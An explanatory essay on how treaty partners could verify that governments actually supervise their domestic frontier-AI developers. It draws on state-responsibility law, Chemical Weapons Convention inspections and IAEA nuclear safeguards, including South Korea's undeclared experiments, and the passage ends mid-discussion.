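# Verifying that states actually supervise their own AI companies under a treaty

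## Treaties bind states, but companies train the models

A treaty on artificial intelligence would bind the states that sign it, but most of the conduct it aimed to change would be that of companies. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) argue for regulating civilian AI first, partly because the private sector does most frontier development. A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the time. A government that joins the treaty therefore makes a promise about how companies will behave, and it relies on a regulator, the domestic body that licenses, inspects or penalises companies, to keep that promise. This creates the two-level problem, in which a company may break the rule and the regulator may fail to stop it. The other signatories have to judge how well each government supervises its own companies.

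Suppose a treaty requires each party to license every training run above a set threshold of compute (the specialised chips and processing used to train a model). At the first review meeting, one government presents its licensing statute, its new AI agency's budget and a list of sixty inspectors. The other parties confirm that the documents are genuine. During the same months, a developer using a data centre two hours' drive from the agency's office trains a model far above the threshold without a licence.

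The government presented paper compliance, meaning that the required laws, agencies and procedures exist, whatever their effect. Its partners wanted effective oversight, in which the regulator finds violations and changes company behaviour, even when doing so harms the interests of the company or the state. That last condition is the most demanding. Fines against three start-ups, for example, are little evidence of how an agency would treat the country's largest developer during its most valuable training run.

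### From the treaty down to the training run

The chain runs from treaty to statute to regulator to company to training run. The upper links leave evidence that anyone can read. A foreign lawyer can compare the statute with the treaty and notice, for example, that the statute exempts "research" runs or sets the threshold too high. The regulator's budget and staff list are nearly as easy to get. But none of this evidence shows whether the regulator has ever stopped a company.

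The regulator's files are more revealing. They include inspection reports, licence refusals, letters to companies, and cases that one person opened and another closed, but governments publish these selectively. The company holds chip purchase orders, cloud contracts, internal approvals and experiment logs, and its engineers remember what they worked on.

A training run leaves physical traces because it needs many chips in buildings that draw a lot of power. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), an overview of verification methods from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes inspectors who would count chips in data centres, examine them for tampering and install cameras. Chips could also help to confirm their own location by exchanging signals with several servers, since the delay limits how far away each server can be. But a chip count only establishes a site's capacity, and inspectors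 looking at the racks would see little difference between a licensed run and an unlicensed one.

### Four ways for supervision to fail

Even if the partners learn of the unlicensed run, they still have to work out what went wrong at the agency, and there are at least four possible explanations.

The agency may not have known about the training run. Perhaps it relies on companies to announce their own runs, and this developer rented its chips through a subsidiary and announced nothing. Interviews with the inspectors will not reveal this, because they cannot report a run they do not know about. It is more useful to compare the agency's register of data centres with a list that someone else has compiled from chip shipments, grid connections or satellite images. A large site missing from the register confirms that the agency overlooked it.

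An agency may also have the information it needs but no staff able to interpret it. For example, a developer might report one large run as three small ones, each under the threshold, in a filing that an experienced engineer would question within an afternoon. Comparing the agency's register with other lists would not reveal the problem, because the register is complete. Examining the agency's work would. Its inspectors could be given an old file with known faults, or outside experts could repeat an inspection the agency has finished. Headcount is a poor substitute for these tests, since an agency with sixty inspectors may have only four who have ever trained a model.

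A captured regulator would pass both of those tests. Its inspectors find the violation and understand it, but a superior softens the report because the company has influence over the agency. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, a post that applies a treaty proposal from the campaign group ControlAI to Chinese politics, describes how this could happen. In its scenario, regulators start by following the treaty, and then pressure from AI labs and local officials gradually leads them to adjust or sidestep its requirements. If capture is that gradual, a review in the treaty's first year will miss it. Reviewers would have to return later and trace individual findings from start to finish, checking what the inspector recommended, who changed it, and whether a smaller company got the same leniency. The post suggests that treaty designers stop assuming regulators will be independent and focus on verifiability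 and competence. Competence addresses the previous failure, but a captured agency can be very competent, so guarding against capture would depend mostly on verifiability.

In the last case, the government wants the training run to go ahead, and the regulator helps to hide it, for example by backdating a licence or warning the company before a visit. Officials handle the registers, examinations and case files at some point and will have prepared them to conceal the run. Only evidence outside the state's control is therefore useful, such as a foreign chip maker's sales records, an informant's account, or what inspectors see on a short-notice visit.

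Misjudging why an agency supervises poorly can lead to a remedy that fails or does harm. Training will not make a captured agency independent of the companies it supervises, and accusing an honest but understaffed agency of deceit may end the cooperation that would have repaired it.

Treaty designers can respond with direct verification, in which outside inspectors or instruments check the company or facility themselves. Article IX of the draft treaty on the companion website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* proposes a strong form of this, keeping auditors from an international agency inside selected high-risk organisations. With indirect verification, outsiders check the domestic regulator and rely on it to check the company. Trager and colleagues prefer indirect verification and would have an international body certify states instead of firms. They argue that domestic regulators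 can react quickly to a violation, and that states with frontier developers worry less about their secrets if foreigners stay out of the laboratories. They also warn that some states might try to use a monitoring organisation to get at a laboratory's technology.

Their proposal leaves room for international monitoring of firms as a service to states that want it. That seems wise, because indirect verification is poor at detecting concealment, but a state that is hiding a training run is unlikely to ask for the service. The choice also matters before anyone signs, because the political feasibility of an AI agreement can depend on whether states can verify it, as Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verification for International AI Governance*.

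### When a company's act becomes the state's breach

The settled starting point in international law is the 2001 articles on state responsibility by the International Law Commission, the United Nations body that codifies international law. They include rules on attribution, which determine when an act counts as the state's own. A state is responsible for the acts of its organs and of people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. It is not responsible for the acts of private persons merely because they live or incorporate there, but it can still be responsible for its own failure to act. In the Commission's example, private individuals seize an embassy. The seizure is not the host state's act, but the host state breaches its duty if it fails to take all necessary steps to protect the embassy or regain control of it.

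Under these rules, the unlicensed training run is not in itself an act of the state. But the regulator is a state organ, so its neglect counts as one. If the government instructed the company to train the model, the run is also an act of the state. The government cannot defend itself by arguing that its own statute permitted the run, because under the Commission's articles, domestic legality does not excuse an international breach.

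The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which settles disputes between states, considered how closely a state must supervise companies in *Pulp Mills* (2010), a case that Argentina brought against Uruguay over mills on the river between them. The court applied a duty of due diligence, which requires a state to make adequate efforts to prevent harm but not to guarantee a result. *Procedure and Substance in International Environmental Law*, an essay from the European Society of International Law (ESIL), quotes the court as requiring suitable rules and also "a certain level of vigilance in their enforcement", with administrative control over public and private operators, so adopting rules without enforcing them is not enough. The court also held that information from the mill operators could not replace the information Uruguay itself owed to the joint river commission. By analogy, an AI developer's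 published safety report would not replace the state's declaration, its formal statement to treaty partners about activities on its territory.

The closest legal model of the two-level problem comes from deep-sea mining. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a private company may mine the international seabed only if a state sponsors it. The Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea explained the sponsor's duties in *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011). The judges reasoned that the convention binds only states, so it reaches companies by obliging states to "ensure" that the companies comply. They thought it would be unreasonable to hold a state liable for every violation by a company, but unsatisfactory to let the state rely on the rule that private conduct is not its own. They therefore read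 "ensure" as requiring the sponsor to "deploy adequate means", make its best possible efforts and "do the utmost", but not to guarantee that the company complies.

The judges added that riskier activities call for stricter diligence, and that measures that were once sufficient can become insufficient as knowledge advances, which in AI could happen within months. A state may need to set up active supervision as well as pass laws. The judges also found that a private contract between the state and a company is not enough, partly because of the convention's wording and partly because outsiders would find it difficult to verify, from public measures, that the state had met its obligations. The second reason also applies to voluntary agreements between governments and AI developers.

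The ICJ extended this reasoning in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. Völkerrechtsblog's *The Private Life of the ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* notes the court's finding that the duty to cut emissions under the Paris Agreement covers "activities carried out by private actors". The court also said that a state that fails to regulate private emitters with due diligence commits a breach through its own omission, even if the emissions themselves are not attributed to it.

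In the same opinion, the court tied the standard to each state's capabilities, and accepted that a state without the means to obtain and act on scientific information may not be in breach when it fails to take preventive measures. For AI, this means that an agency lacking skill or staff could leave a dangerous training run unsupervised without putting its government in breach. A rich country with several frontier developers could hardly use that excuse, but a poorer one that hosts a rented data centre might.

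None of these rulings concerned AI. An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, says states "arguably" already owe a duty of care over AI agents that people develop or deploy on their territory. A treaty would do better to state that duty explicitly.

### Why effort is harder to check than a ban

Under a flat ban, by contrast, each state guarantees that no run above the threshold takes place on its territory. One such run is enough to prove a breach, but proving that there was none is much harder. *Verification for International AI Governance* treats this "asymmetric burden of proof" for negative claims as a separate topic.

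If a treaty requires states to exercise due diligence over their AI companies, a company's violation doesn't prove that its state failed to supervise it, and a clean record doesn't prove that the state did. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) accepted both points for seabed mining. A sponsoring state that did everything the convention required is not liable for damage its contractor causes, but a state that neglected its duties is in breach even if no damage follows. Similarly, an unlicensed training run may have slipped past a good regulator, and a year with no recorded violations may mean either that companies complied or that nobody checked.

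A clean enforcement record can be weak evidence of good supervision, because good supervision reduces violations but also detects a larger share of them. In a hypothetical example, two countries have ten developers each. In the country with good supervision, each company has a 5% chance of breaking the rule in a given year, and the regulator catches 80% of violations. In the country with poor supervision, the chance is 30%, and the regulator catches 10%. The probability that a given company appears on the regulator's record is 0.05 × 0.8, or 4%, in the first country and 0.3 × 0.1, or 3%, in the second. If the companies act independently, the chance of a year with no recorded violations is 0.96¹⁰, about 66%, under good supervision and 0.97¹⁰, about 74%, under poor supervision.

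The violations that the regulator missed are far more informative. They occur at 1% of companies (0.05 × 0.2) in the first country and 27% (0.3 × 0.9) in the second. If outsiders could check a random sample of companies, they could quickly tell the two countries apart. This is a reason to include some direct verification even in a treaty that relies mostly on domestic regulators.

Drafters can also include duties that a state either meets or breaches, however hard it tried. Besides the duty to ensure compliance, ITLOS listed "direct obligations" that the sponsoring state itself owes, including a duty to assist the international seabed authority. It held that a state that breaches one of these cannot invoke the exemption that protects a diligent sponsor. An AI treaty could oblige each state to keep a register of large data centres, hand over the file on every refused licence and admit inspectors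 within two days. Drafters would have to choose such duties carefully, because a state could meet many of them and still supervise badly. A duty to admit inspectors to sites they pick at random would be more useful than a duty to publish the agency's budget, because the inspectors could find training runs that the regulator missed.

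## Chemical industry declarations and inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives international inspectors the right to enter private factories, and they choose many of those factories at random. The convention took effect in 1997, binds 193 states and bans chemical weapons outright. Many of the ingredients for these weapons also go into inks, pesticides and plastics, so private companies own much of the equipment that could make a weapon. By the end of August 2025, the treaty's body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, had carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 states, according to its background paper for a United Nations conference, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025).

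### From the treaty to the factory gate

Most of the convention's rules for companies come from two articles. Under Article VII, each state must prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the convention forbids the state itself to do. It must set criminal penalties, apply them to its nationals abroad, and name a national authority, the office that deals with the OPCW. Article VI, which covers peaceful chemistry, requires each state to declare the plants that handle relevant chemicals and open them to inspection.

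A plant's reporting duties depend on what it makes. Schedule 1 of the convention lists chemicals with little or no peaceful purpose, such as sarin. Schedule 2 lists chemicals that have some legitimate uses but that industry does not make in large commercial quantities, such as thiodiglycol, a solvent for inks and dyes that is easily converted into mustard gas. Schedule 3 lists chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene. The convention also covers a large group of "other chemical production facilities", which make organic chemicals that are on none of these lists. According to the US *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*, these facilities are declared in order to identify plants that could produce warfare agents or their precursors. They are the closest parallel to large data centres, which an AI treaty would also cover because of what their equipment could do.

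In its annual report for 2024, the OPCW (2025) counted 5,502 declarable facilities, of which 5,072 were large enough to be open to inspection. The last column of the table shows the number of inspectable facilities divided by the number visited that year.

| Type of plant | Declarable | Open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Years to visit each once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 28 | 11 | 2.5 |
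| Schedule 2 | 457 | 229 | 42 | 5.5 |
| Schedule 3 | 400 | 374 | 10 | 37 |
| Other | 4,617 | 4,441 | 137 | 32 |

Inspectors also spend longer at the riskier sites. The same report's figures work out to about 21 inspector-days per visit at Schedule 1 sites, 18 at Schedule 2 sites and 8 at the other facilities. The pattern was much the same in 2025, when the OPCW carried out 200 inspections in 39 states, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

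### One plant's figures, there and back

Suppose a British company makes 40 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year. British law requires it to report its figures to the national authority and admit OPCW inspectors. The authority deals with about 350 organisations each year, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. By the start of November, the authority tells the OPCW what the plant expects to do in the coming year. If the company later plans something extra, the convention requires a further declaration at least five days before the work begins. After the year ends, the authority has 90 days to report what the plant actually did. It also combines the company's figures with those of other firms and sends the OPCW national totals for each chemical, with imports and exports broken down by country.

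The OPCW doesn't receive everything the authority collects. In the United States, for example, trading companies and some smaller plants file reports that count towards the national totals, but under federal regulations (15 C.F.R. Part 710) the government does not pass on their individual data. If the government adds up the figures wrongly, the OPCW cannot trace the error to a company.

The plant's 40 tonnes is well above the 10-tonne inspection threshold for its chemical. When the OPCW selects the plant, it notifies the British government, which alerts the company and provides escorts. The convention's Verification Annex requires at least 48 hours' notice before inspectors reach a Schedule 2 site, and they may stay for up to 96 hours. For Schedule 3 plants and the other facilities, the notice is 120 hours and the visit lasts no more than 24 hours.

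At the thiodiglycol plant, inspectors may follow the chemical from the delivery area through storage and the reaction vessels to the waste treatment. They check the records against the declaration and may take samples. Access to the other facilities is narrower. The state can limit what inspectors see to protect trade secrets, and inspectors read records only if both sides agree that it would help. In both cases, inspectors mainly check whether the plant is making something it has not declared, above all a Schedule 1 chemical. They then write up preliminary findings, and the template for these is in a UK government guide for plants (2016). The state can comment before the report becomes final.

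These visits seem to examine the national authority at least as much as the company. In 2024 the inspectors recorded no "uncertainties" at any of the 200 sites, although 11 visits raised issues that needed further attention. In 108 cases they recommended that the state provide more information in its declarations. Declaration errors had also led inspectors to three plants that did not qualify for inspection. An authority that makes such errors probably does not know its industry well, and the OPCW would have had trouble learning this from documents alone.

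Inspectors rarely take and analyse chemical samples. They did so on six of the 200 visits in 2024, and on none in 2021 or 2022. They mostly rely on records, equipment and what staff tell them.

### Laws and deadlines

By 31 July 2025, all but one of the member states had named a national authority, according to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025). Only 130 had laws covering all seven of the initial measures that the OPCW tracks, such as penalties and controls on chemicals. Another 36 had laws covering some of the measures, and the remaining 27 had passed none or had not reported any. At least 62 countries therefore have an office in charge of the convention but lack some of the laws it would need.

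States supply this information themselves. The OPCW asked all of them for an update in March 2025, received 136 replies, and generally left the entries for the remaining states unchanged. Some states described weaker legislation than they had reported in earlier years, which the OPCW thinks may partly reflect poor record-keeping in national offices. Even completely accurate answers would show only compliance on paper, because none of the seven measures covers how often an authority visits plants or prosecutes anyone.

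Deadlines are a slightly better test, because they show whether the office functions. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) records that 72 states submitted their declarations for 2025 by the deadline of 31 March 2026, including six that had nothing to declare. The year before, 76 had met the deadline, out of 101 that eventually filed. Belgium was a day late that year, which is insignificant. Kuwait was almost a year late and filed only a day before its next declaration was due, which suggests that its office had stopped working for a time, though it filed the next declaration on time. At the end of 2024, Tonga was the only state that had never made an initial industry declaration, according to a separate OPCW report (2025).

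### When exporter and importer disagree

A state can file its declaration on time and still get the figures wrong. The OPCW can cross-check trade figures because the exporting and importing states each declare the same transfer. The Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) describes two kinds of mismatch. Either one state declares an export above a threshold and its partner declares no import, or both declare the trade but their figures differ by more than the threshold.

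For Schedule 3 chemicals, the threshold for a discrepancy between two states' declarations is 30 tonnes. Suppose one country declares that it exported 200 tonnes of phosphorus trichloride, which is used to make pesticides, and its partner declares that it imported 180 tonnes. The 20-tonne gap is below the threshold. If the partner had declared 150 tonnes, the OPCW would treat the 50-tonne gap as a discrepancy and take it up with both states.

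States declared 807 transfers above the thresholds for 2023, and 567 of them (70%), involving 89 states, did not match in this comparison. The Stimson Center gives almost the same proportion for 2019, 581 out of 817.

Chemical smuggling on that scale is very unlikely. The OPCW's *Survey on the Implementation of National Measures* (2017) reports that the most common causes of mismatches are differences in how states apply the agreed rules and collect their data. Judging by the survey's questions, one authority may take its figures from customs and another from companies, or a state may declare the full weight of a mixture when its partner counts only part of it or leaves it out. A cargo may also leave port in December and arrive in January, so that the two states record it in different years. Before 2017, phosgene, phosphorus trichloride and several other scheduled chemicals shared one international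 customs code. Each of the most traded chemicals was due to get a more specific code that year, but the share of mismatches was still about 70% in 2023.

Because honest errors are so common, a mismatch is only weak evidence of diversion. Suppose that a diverted shipment always causes a mismatch and an honest one causes a mismatch 70% of the time. A mismatch then multiplies the odds of diversion by 1/0.7, or about 1.4. If states reduced the rate for honest shipments to 5%, a mismatch would multiply the odds by 20. Improving customs codes and reporting rules could therefore help detection more than adding analysts at the OPCW.

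Mismatches are more useful for judging the authorities. A single mismatch doesn't show which state made the error, but if one country's import figures disagree with those of ten exporters, and the exporters' figures agree with everyone else's, the importer is probably at fault. The OPCW's annual report gives only worldwide totals, so outsiders cannot make this comparison.

An AI treaty could apply the same method to shipments of advanced chips. Chips can be counted and can carry serial numbers, so governments should have fewer honest disagreements about them than about tonnes of a chemical mixture. The method would still miss shipments that neither government declared, chips that a country made for itself, and anything that happened to chips after they arrived.

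### The odds of visiting a violator

Trade data cannot reveal what happens inside a plant, and the OPCW can visit only a few plants each year. Let N be the number of plants, m the number that break the rules and n the number that inspectors visit at random. C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n plants from N, and C(N−m, n) of those choices contain no violator. The chance of visiting at least one violator is therefore

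1 − C(N−m, n) / C(N, n).

In 2024, inspectors visited 137 of the 4,441 other chemical production facilities. If a single plant was breaking the rules, the chance that inspectors visited it was 3.1%. With ten violators, the chance that they visited at least one was 27%, and it would take 23 violators to raise that chance above one half. If inspectors recognise a violation only half the time when they visit, the chance of catching at least one of the ten falls to about 14%.

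The OPCW's selection method makes a site that falls into several categories less likely to be chosen again once inspectors have visited it. The convention also caps a country's yearly inspections of Schedule 3 plants and other facilities at three plus 5% of the declared sites, or at 20, whichever is lower. In a country with 1,000 of these sites, inspectors can therefore visit no more than 2% of them a year, so the largest chemical industries have the smallest share of their sites inspected.

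Money and access also limit the number of inspections. The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections in 2019 but only 80 in 2021, during the pandemic. It plans 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027, but the director-general warned in March 2026 that insecurity, travel costs and restrictions in some countries might prevent it from completing all of the 2026 inspections.

If there were ten frontier developers, an inspectorate could visit them all with a twentieth of the OPCW's annual number of inspections, so it would not need to choose among them at random. Visiting only three at random would give it a 30% chance of reaching a single violator, or a 53% chance of reaching at least one of two. Inspectors would still face a sampling problem within each company. If a developer carried out 1,000 training runs, five of them illegal, and inspectors examined 50 at random, they would have a 23% chance of finding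 at least one illegal run. They would do much better to examine every run above a compute threshold, if they could find those runs in the company's records.

The formula also assumes that N includes every plant. An undeclared plant cannot be selected, however many inspectors there are. Syria is the clearest case, although there the government itself ran the hidden programme. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and later amended its first declaration 20 times, adding, among other things, a production facility and four research sites. The OPCW could never confirm that the declaration was complete. After the government fell in December 2024, its successors let inspectors in, and the OPCW now says that more than 100 locations may have been involved.

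### How the United States limited its own exposure

A state can also openly fail to declare its industry. The United States ratified the convention just before it took effect in April 1997, and its first declarations were due within 30 days. It declared its weapons, but no US law required private companies to report. Congress passed one, the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act, in October 1998. The Commerce Department issued the detailed rules at the end of 1999, and the industry declarations followed in 2000. For about three years, inspectors could visit commercial plants in other countries but not in the United States, which has one of the world's largest chemical industries.

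The Act also lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, although the convention provides no such exception. As a condition of ratification, the Senate had already barred inspectors from sending samples taken in the United States to foreign laboratories. The president's power would not excuse a breach of the treaty, but it makes a refusal lawful under US law, and other governments could cite it to justify their own exceptions.

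The delay may be the more relevant part for an AI treaty. The United States was a committed party with capable officials, yet it took three years after ratification to get declarations from companies. A frontier developer can train several generations of models in that time. Negotiators could avoid the gap by having the treaty take effect for a state only once its companies are legally required to report and admit inspectors.

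### The inspection that no state has requested

The convention addresses hidden sites through challenge inspections, which any member state can demand at any location in another, declared or not. Inspectors can arrive after 12 hours' notice, and the accused state has no right to refuse them (Wasil, Barnett et al., *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). Only a three-quarters vote against the inspection in the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council, or 31 votes, can stop it. As of October 2025, no state had ever requested a challenge inspection.

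States hesitate to request challenge inspections partly because the accuser may have to reveal how it learned about the site, invites a similar demand in return, and risks being wrong in public. The convention lets the accused state keep inspectors out of the site for up to 108 hours after they land, and a government can remove a good deal in that time. If the inspectors then find nothing, the accused state comes away with a clean report. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, who studied arms-control inspections at Uppsala University, add in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that states tend not to use challenge inspections when a great power backs the violator.

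States also have milder options, and prefer them. At Ukraine's request, the OPCW has made three technical visits there and confirmed that samples from the battlefield contained the riot control agent CS. In February 2026 five European governments wrote to the OPCW that their investigations had found that the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny had been poisoned with the toxin epibatidine. The director-general's account of the case the following month mentions letters and a joint statement, but no request for an inspection.

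The OPCW's staff cannot fill the gap themselves. The director-general told the council that they had "no authority to act on [their] own initiative" on the allegations of chemical weapons use in Sudan's civil war, and that the matter was for the member states. An unused power may still deter some governments, but it evidently did not deter Syria's, which continued its concealment for more than a decade.

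Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that an AI treaty use automatic triggers, so that unusual patterns in computing activity would lead to an inspection without any state having to accuse another. This would remove the political obstacle but depend heavily on clean data. If every trade mismatch under the chemical convention triggered an inspection, the OPCW would have had 567 to carry out for one year's trade, almost three times its total number of industry inspections. An overloaded inspectorate would start choosing which anomalies to inspect, and governments would lobby it over those choices. A better design might let the inspectorate's staff order a visit after a first round of questions had failed to explain an anomaly.

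### Inspecting software instead of chemicals

Most OPCW inspections take place at plants whose products are legitimate, so inspectors already deal with equipment that could serve civilian or weapons purposes. Andersson Sundén and colleagues consider dual use harder to handle in AI, because the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, while sarin has no civilian use. That contrast holds for sarin but not for the equipment at most inspected plants. Chemical inspectors do have the advantage of knowing what a violation looks like. A laboratory can compare a sample with a database of known compounds and report whether a banned one is present. No comparable test establishes that a model is dangerous, since the result depends on which tasks the testers try and how skilfully they prompt the model.

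Evidence in software is also easier to remove than chemical evidence. Traces of a chemical can stay in pipes and drains after a clean-up, so five days' notice may not ruin an inspection. In five days a developer could copy a model to another country and delete the original along with its logs. An AI inspectorate would need to give much shorter notice, or have records that the company could not alter afterwards, such as usage data that the chips or the data centre's operator sent to an outside body during training.

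Annual declarations would also suit AI poorly. A chemical plant's activity in January may not appear in a declaration until the end of March the following year, nearly 15 months later. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the convention's 1997 procedures still largely work because chemical weapons have hardly changed, whereas AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months. The convention requires unplanned activities to be declared at least five days before they start, and this rule is a better model for large training runs than the annual reports. The treaty body would also need the power to revise thresholds and inspection methods without renegotiating the treaty.

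Staffing would be difficult even with only ten companies to visit. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, inspectors at the OPCW and its nuclear counterpart earn roughly $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also limits its staff to seven years' service, so it already loses experienced people. An AI inspectorate with the same limit would lose trained inspectors to the companies they had just inspected, and some of them might go easy on a future employer. It could offer longer careers and require a waiting period before inspectors joined a developer, although the waiting period would make recruitment even harder.

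Confidentiality may be the hardest part of chemical inspections to reproduce for AI. The chemical industry accepted inspections partly because a state can cover a control panel or withhold a formula while still showing that a plant makes no weapons. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a verification proposal for the Biological Weapons Convention over fears for proprietary information. That treaty still has no inspectors. At a frontier developer, inspectors would have to examine a set of files, and anyone who copied those files would have the product. Inspectors could run their tests on the company's own machines and take away only the results, but they would then need some assurance that the model they tested was the one the company had trained.

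## Nuclear inspectors and the state's own accounts

Chemical inspectors compare a plant with what its government has declared. Nuclear inspectors also use their own measurements to test the running accounts that each government must keep of its nuclear material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out these checks, known as safeguards, to verify that states do not divert material from peaceful uses to nuclear weapons. It published the standard terms in *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), or INFCIRC/153. An agreement on these terms covers all the nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, whoever owns it.

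### Three sets of books

The operator of each plant keeps the first set of accounts. It divides the site into areas, measures the material that enters and leaves each one, and takes stock periodically. The state's accounting system, the second tier, checks the operators' work and reports every inventory change to the IAEA within 30 days of the end of the month in which it happened. Within 30 days of each stocktake, it also sends a full balance of the material.

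The IAEA builds its own inventory from these reports, then sends inspectors to compare the reports with the plant's records and those records with the material. The inspectors can measure the material themselves, take duplicates of the plant's samples, check that the plant's instruments read correctly, and seal containers.

The agreement requires the IAEA to make "full use" of the state's system and avoid unnecessary duplication. But the IAEA must also verify the system's findings, partly through "independent measurements and observations", so it cannot accept a government's conclusion just because the government has a well-staffed office. It can inspect less often where the national system works well. It judges this partly by how promptly the state reports, whether the state's figures match the inspectors' own, and how independent the plant operators are of the system that checks them. Comparing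 the figures is especially useful because every visit to a plant also gives the IAEA evidence of how well the regulator is working.

### Eight missing kilograms

For each area, inspectors compare the material that should be there with the material that is. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary calls the difference "material unaccounted for":

material unaccounted for = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory

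"Shipments" here stands for everything that leaves the books, including waste that the plant has measured and discarded.

Suppose a plant that makes plutonium fuel starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 400 kg and ships 380 kg. It should have 120 kg left, but the closing stocktake finds 118 kg. The 2 kg difference is unremarkable, because powders and solutions can't be measured perfectly. The glossary gives an expected uncertainty (one standard deviation) of 0.5% for this type of plant, which is 2 kg on the 400 kg it received.

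If the closing stocktake had found only 112 kg, 8 kg would be missing. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. The gap is four standard deviations, and if measurement errors follow a bell curve, they alone would produce one that large about once in 30,000 balances. The state must file a special report without delay if it believes that the plant may have lost more than an agreed limit. The IAEA can ask for clarification and measure the material again. If the answers are inadequate, it can seek the state's agreement to a special inspection of other locations. If the state and the IAEA disagree, the IAEA's Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, can call on the state to act. If the IAEA still cannot verify that nobody diverted the material, the Board may report the matter to the United Nations Security Council.

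The method works less well at large plants. With ten times the throughput, the standard deviation would be 20 kg, and a plant with nothing missing would show a gap of 8 kg or more about a third of the time. The IAEA therefore also relies on seals and cameras. Checking is easier where operators handle countable items, such as complete fuel assemblies, because the gap should be zero and any other result needs an explanation.

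At a plant of any size, the equation tests only the material in the books.

### South Korea's undeclared experiments

On 23 August 2004, South Korea told the IAEA that scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI), a government-funded body, had used lasers to enrich uranium in 2000. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The scientists had produced 200 milligrams of enriched material from 3.5 kg of natural uranium, averaging 10.2% uranium-235 and peaking at 77%. Most power reactors use fuel with 3% to 5%. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004), KAERI appeared to have run at least ten related experiments since 1993, involving about 14 scientists.

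The plutonium work was much older. In 1981, KAERI irradiated a small bundle of fuel pins, containing about 2.5 kg of depleted uranium, for 82 days in a research reactor in Seoul. The following spring, scientists dissolved the bundle and tried to separate the plutonium that had formed in it. South Korea's inventory report of 31 May 1982 nevertheless listed the bundle as still in the reactor. In September 1983, South Korea told the IAEA that the bundle had never been irradiated and had been discarded. That entry removed the uranium from the accounts, so the material balance would have shown nothing missing. The glossary lists overstated discards among the ways to conceal a diversion.

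Inspectors uncovered further activities during 2004, and each came to light differently.

| Undeclared activity | When it took place | What brought it to light |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical enrichment test | 1979–1981 | An IAEA question based on open sources |
| Plutonium separation | 1982 | Particles in samples from the Seoul site |
| Production of uranium metal | 1980s | IAEA inspections, in part |
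| Laser enrichment | 2000 | South Korea's declaration of August 2004 |

None of these discoveries began with a gap in the accounts. The plutonium inquiry began in November 1997, when the IAEA found two telltale particles in samples from the shielded rooms beside the reactor. Because the technique was fairly new, the IAEA waited until December 1999 to raise the finding with South Korea, which did not acknowledge any plutonium separation. New results in October 2003 confirmed the first ones, and South Korea admitted the experiment the following March, more than six years after the first finding.

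The laser work came to light through the Additional Protocol, which the IAEA designed in the 1990s after finding undeclared nuclear activities in states that already had safeguards. The protocol requires states to declare more, including some research that uses no nuclear material, and gives inspectors access to more places. South Korea signed it in 1999, but it took effect there only in February 2004. The government said it discovered the laser experiments that June, and it reported them with its first declaration under the protocol. To prepare that declaration, officials probably had to ask their laboratories questions that the ordinary accounts had never required.

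### What the government said it did not know

South Korea told the IAEA that its scientists had carried out the uranium metal and plutonium work without the government's knowledge or authorisation. It said that only KAERI's president had approved the laser experiments. The IAEA confirmed that the experiments were small, but in its November 2004 report it did not confirm that the government had been unaware of them. It planned to look further into who had authorised the laser work.

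The government's earlier conduct makes the claim harder to assess. South Korea refused IAEA requests to visit KAERI's laser centre in December 2002 and April 2003. It let inspectors in in March 2004, after the protocol took effect, but did not allow them to take environmental samples. It also kept assuring them that its laser enrichment research involved no nuclear material. South Korea's treaty partners could not rely on that assurance, because officials were either lying about the experiments or vouching for a laboratory they had not properly checked.

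Ignorance did not excuse the state. The IAEA attributed every reporting failure to the Republic of Korea, although KAERI's scientists did the work. The duty to report nuclear material is like the direct obligations of a state that sponsors seabed mining, in that the state either meets it or breaches it. This gives governments a reason to find out what their laboratories are doing, though in this case it evidently was not enough for two decades.

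An AI treaty could require a government to explain how it knows that no unlicensed training run has taken place. A government that had only asked the company could say so and meet the requirement, but its treaty partners could then give the declaration less weight. A government's answer would be stronger if its officials had examined the company's job logs and interviewed its engineers without their managers present.

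### Why the Board did not refer the case

The IAEA's director general called South Korea's failures "a matter of serious concern". The Board agreed, but in the conclusion that the IAEA published on 26 November 2004, it also noted that the quantities were not significant and that there was no sign the experiments had continued. It welcomed South Korea's cooperation and corrections, and asked the director general to report further "as appropriate". It did not refer the case to the Security Council. The Japan Times Weekly (2004) described the criticism as relatively mild.

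The quantities were tiny. The irradiated bundle contained about 0.7 grams of plutonium, less than a ten-thousandth of the 8 kg that the IAEA considers enough for a bomb. But a laboratory experiment can teach scientists how to enrich uranium without producing a useful amount of it, so weight alone doesn't show how serious the violation was.

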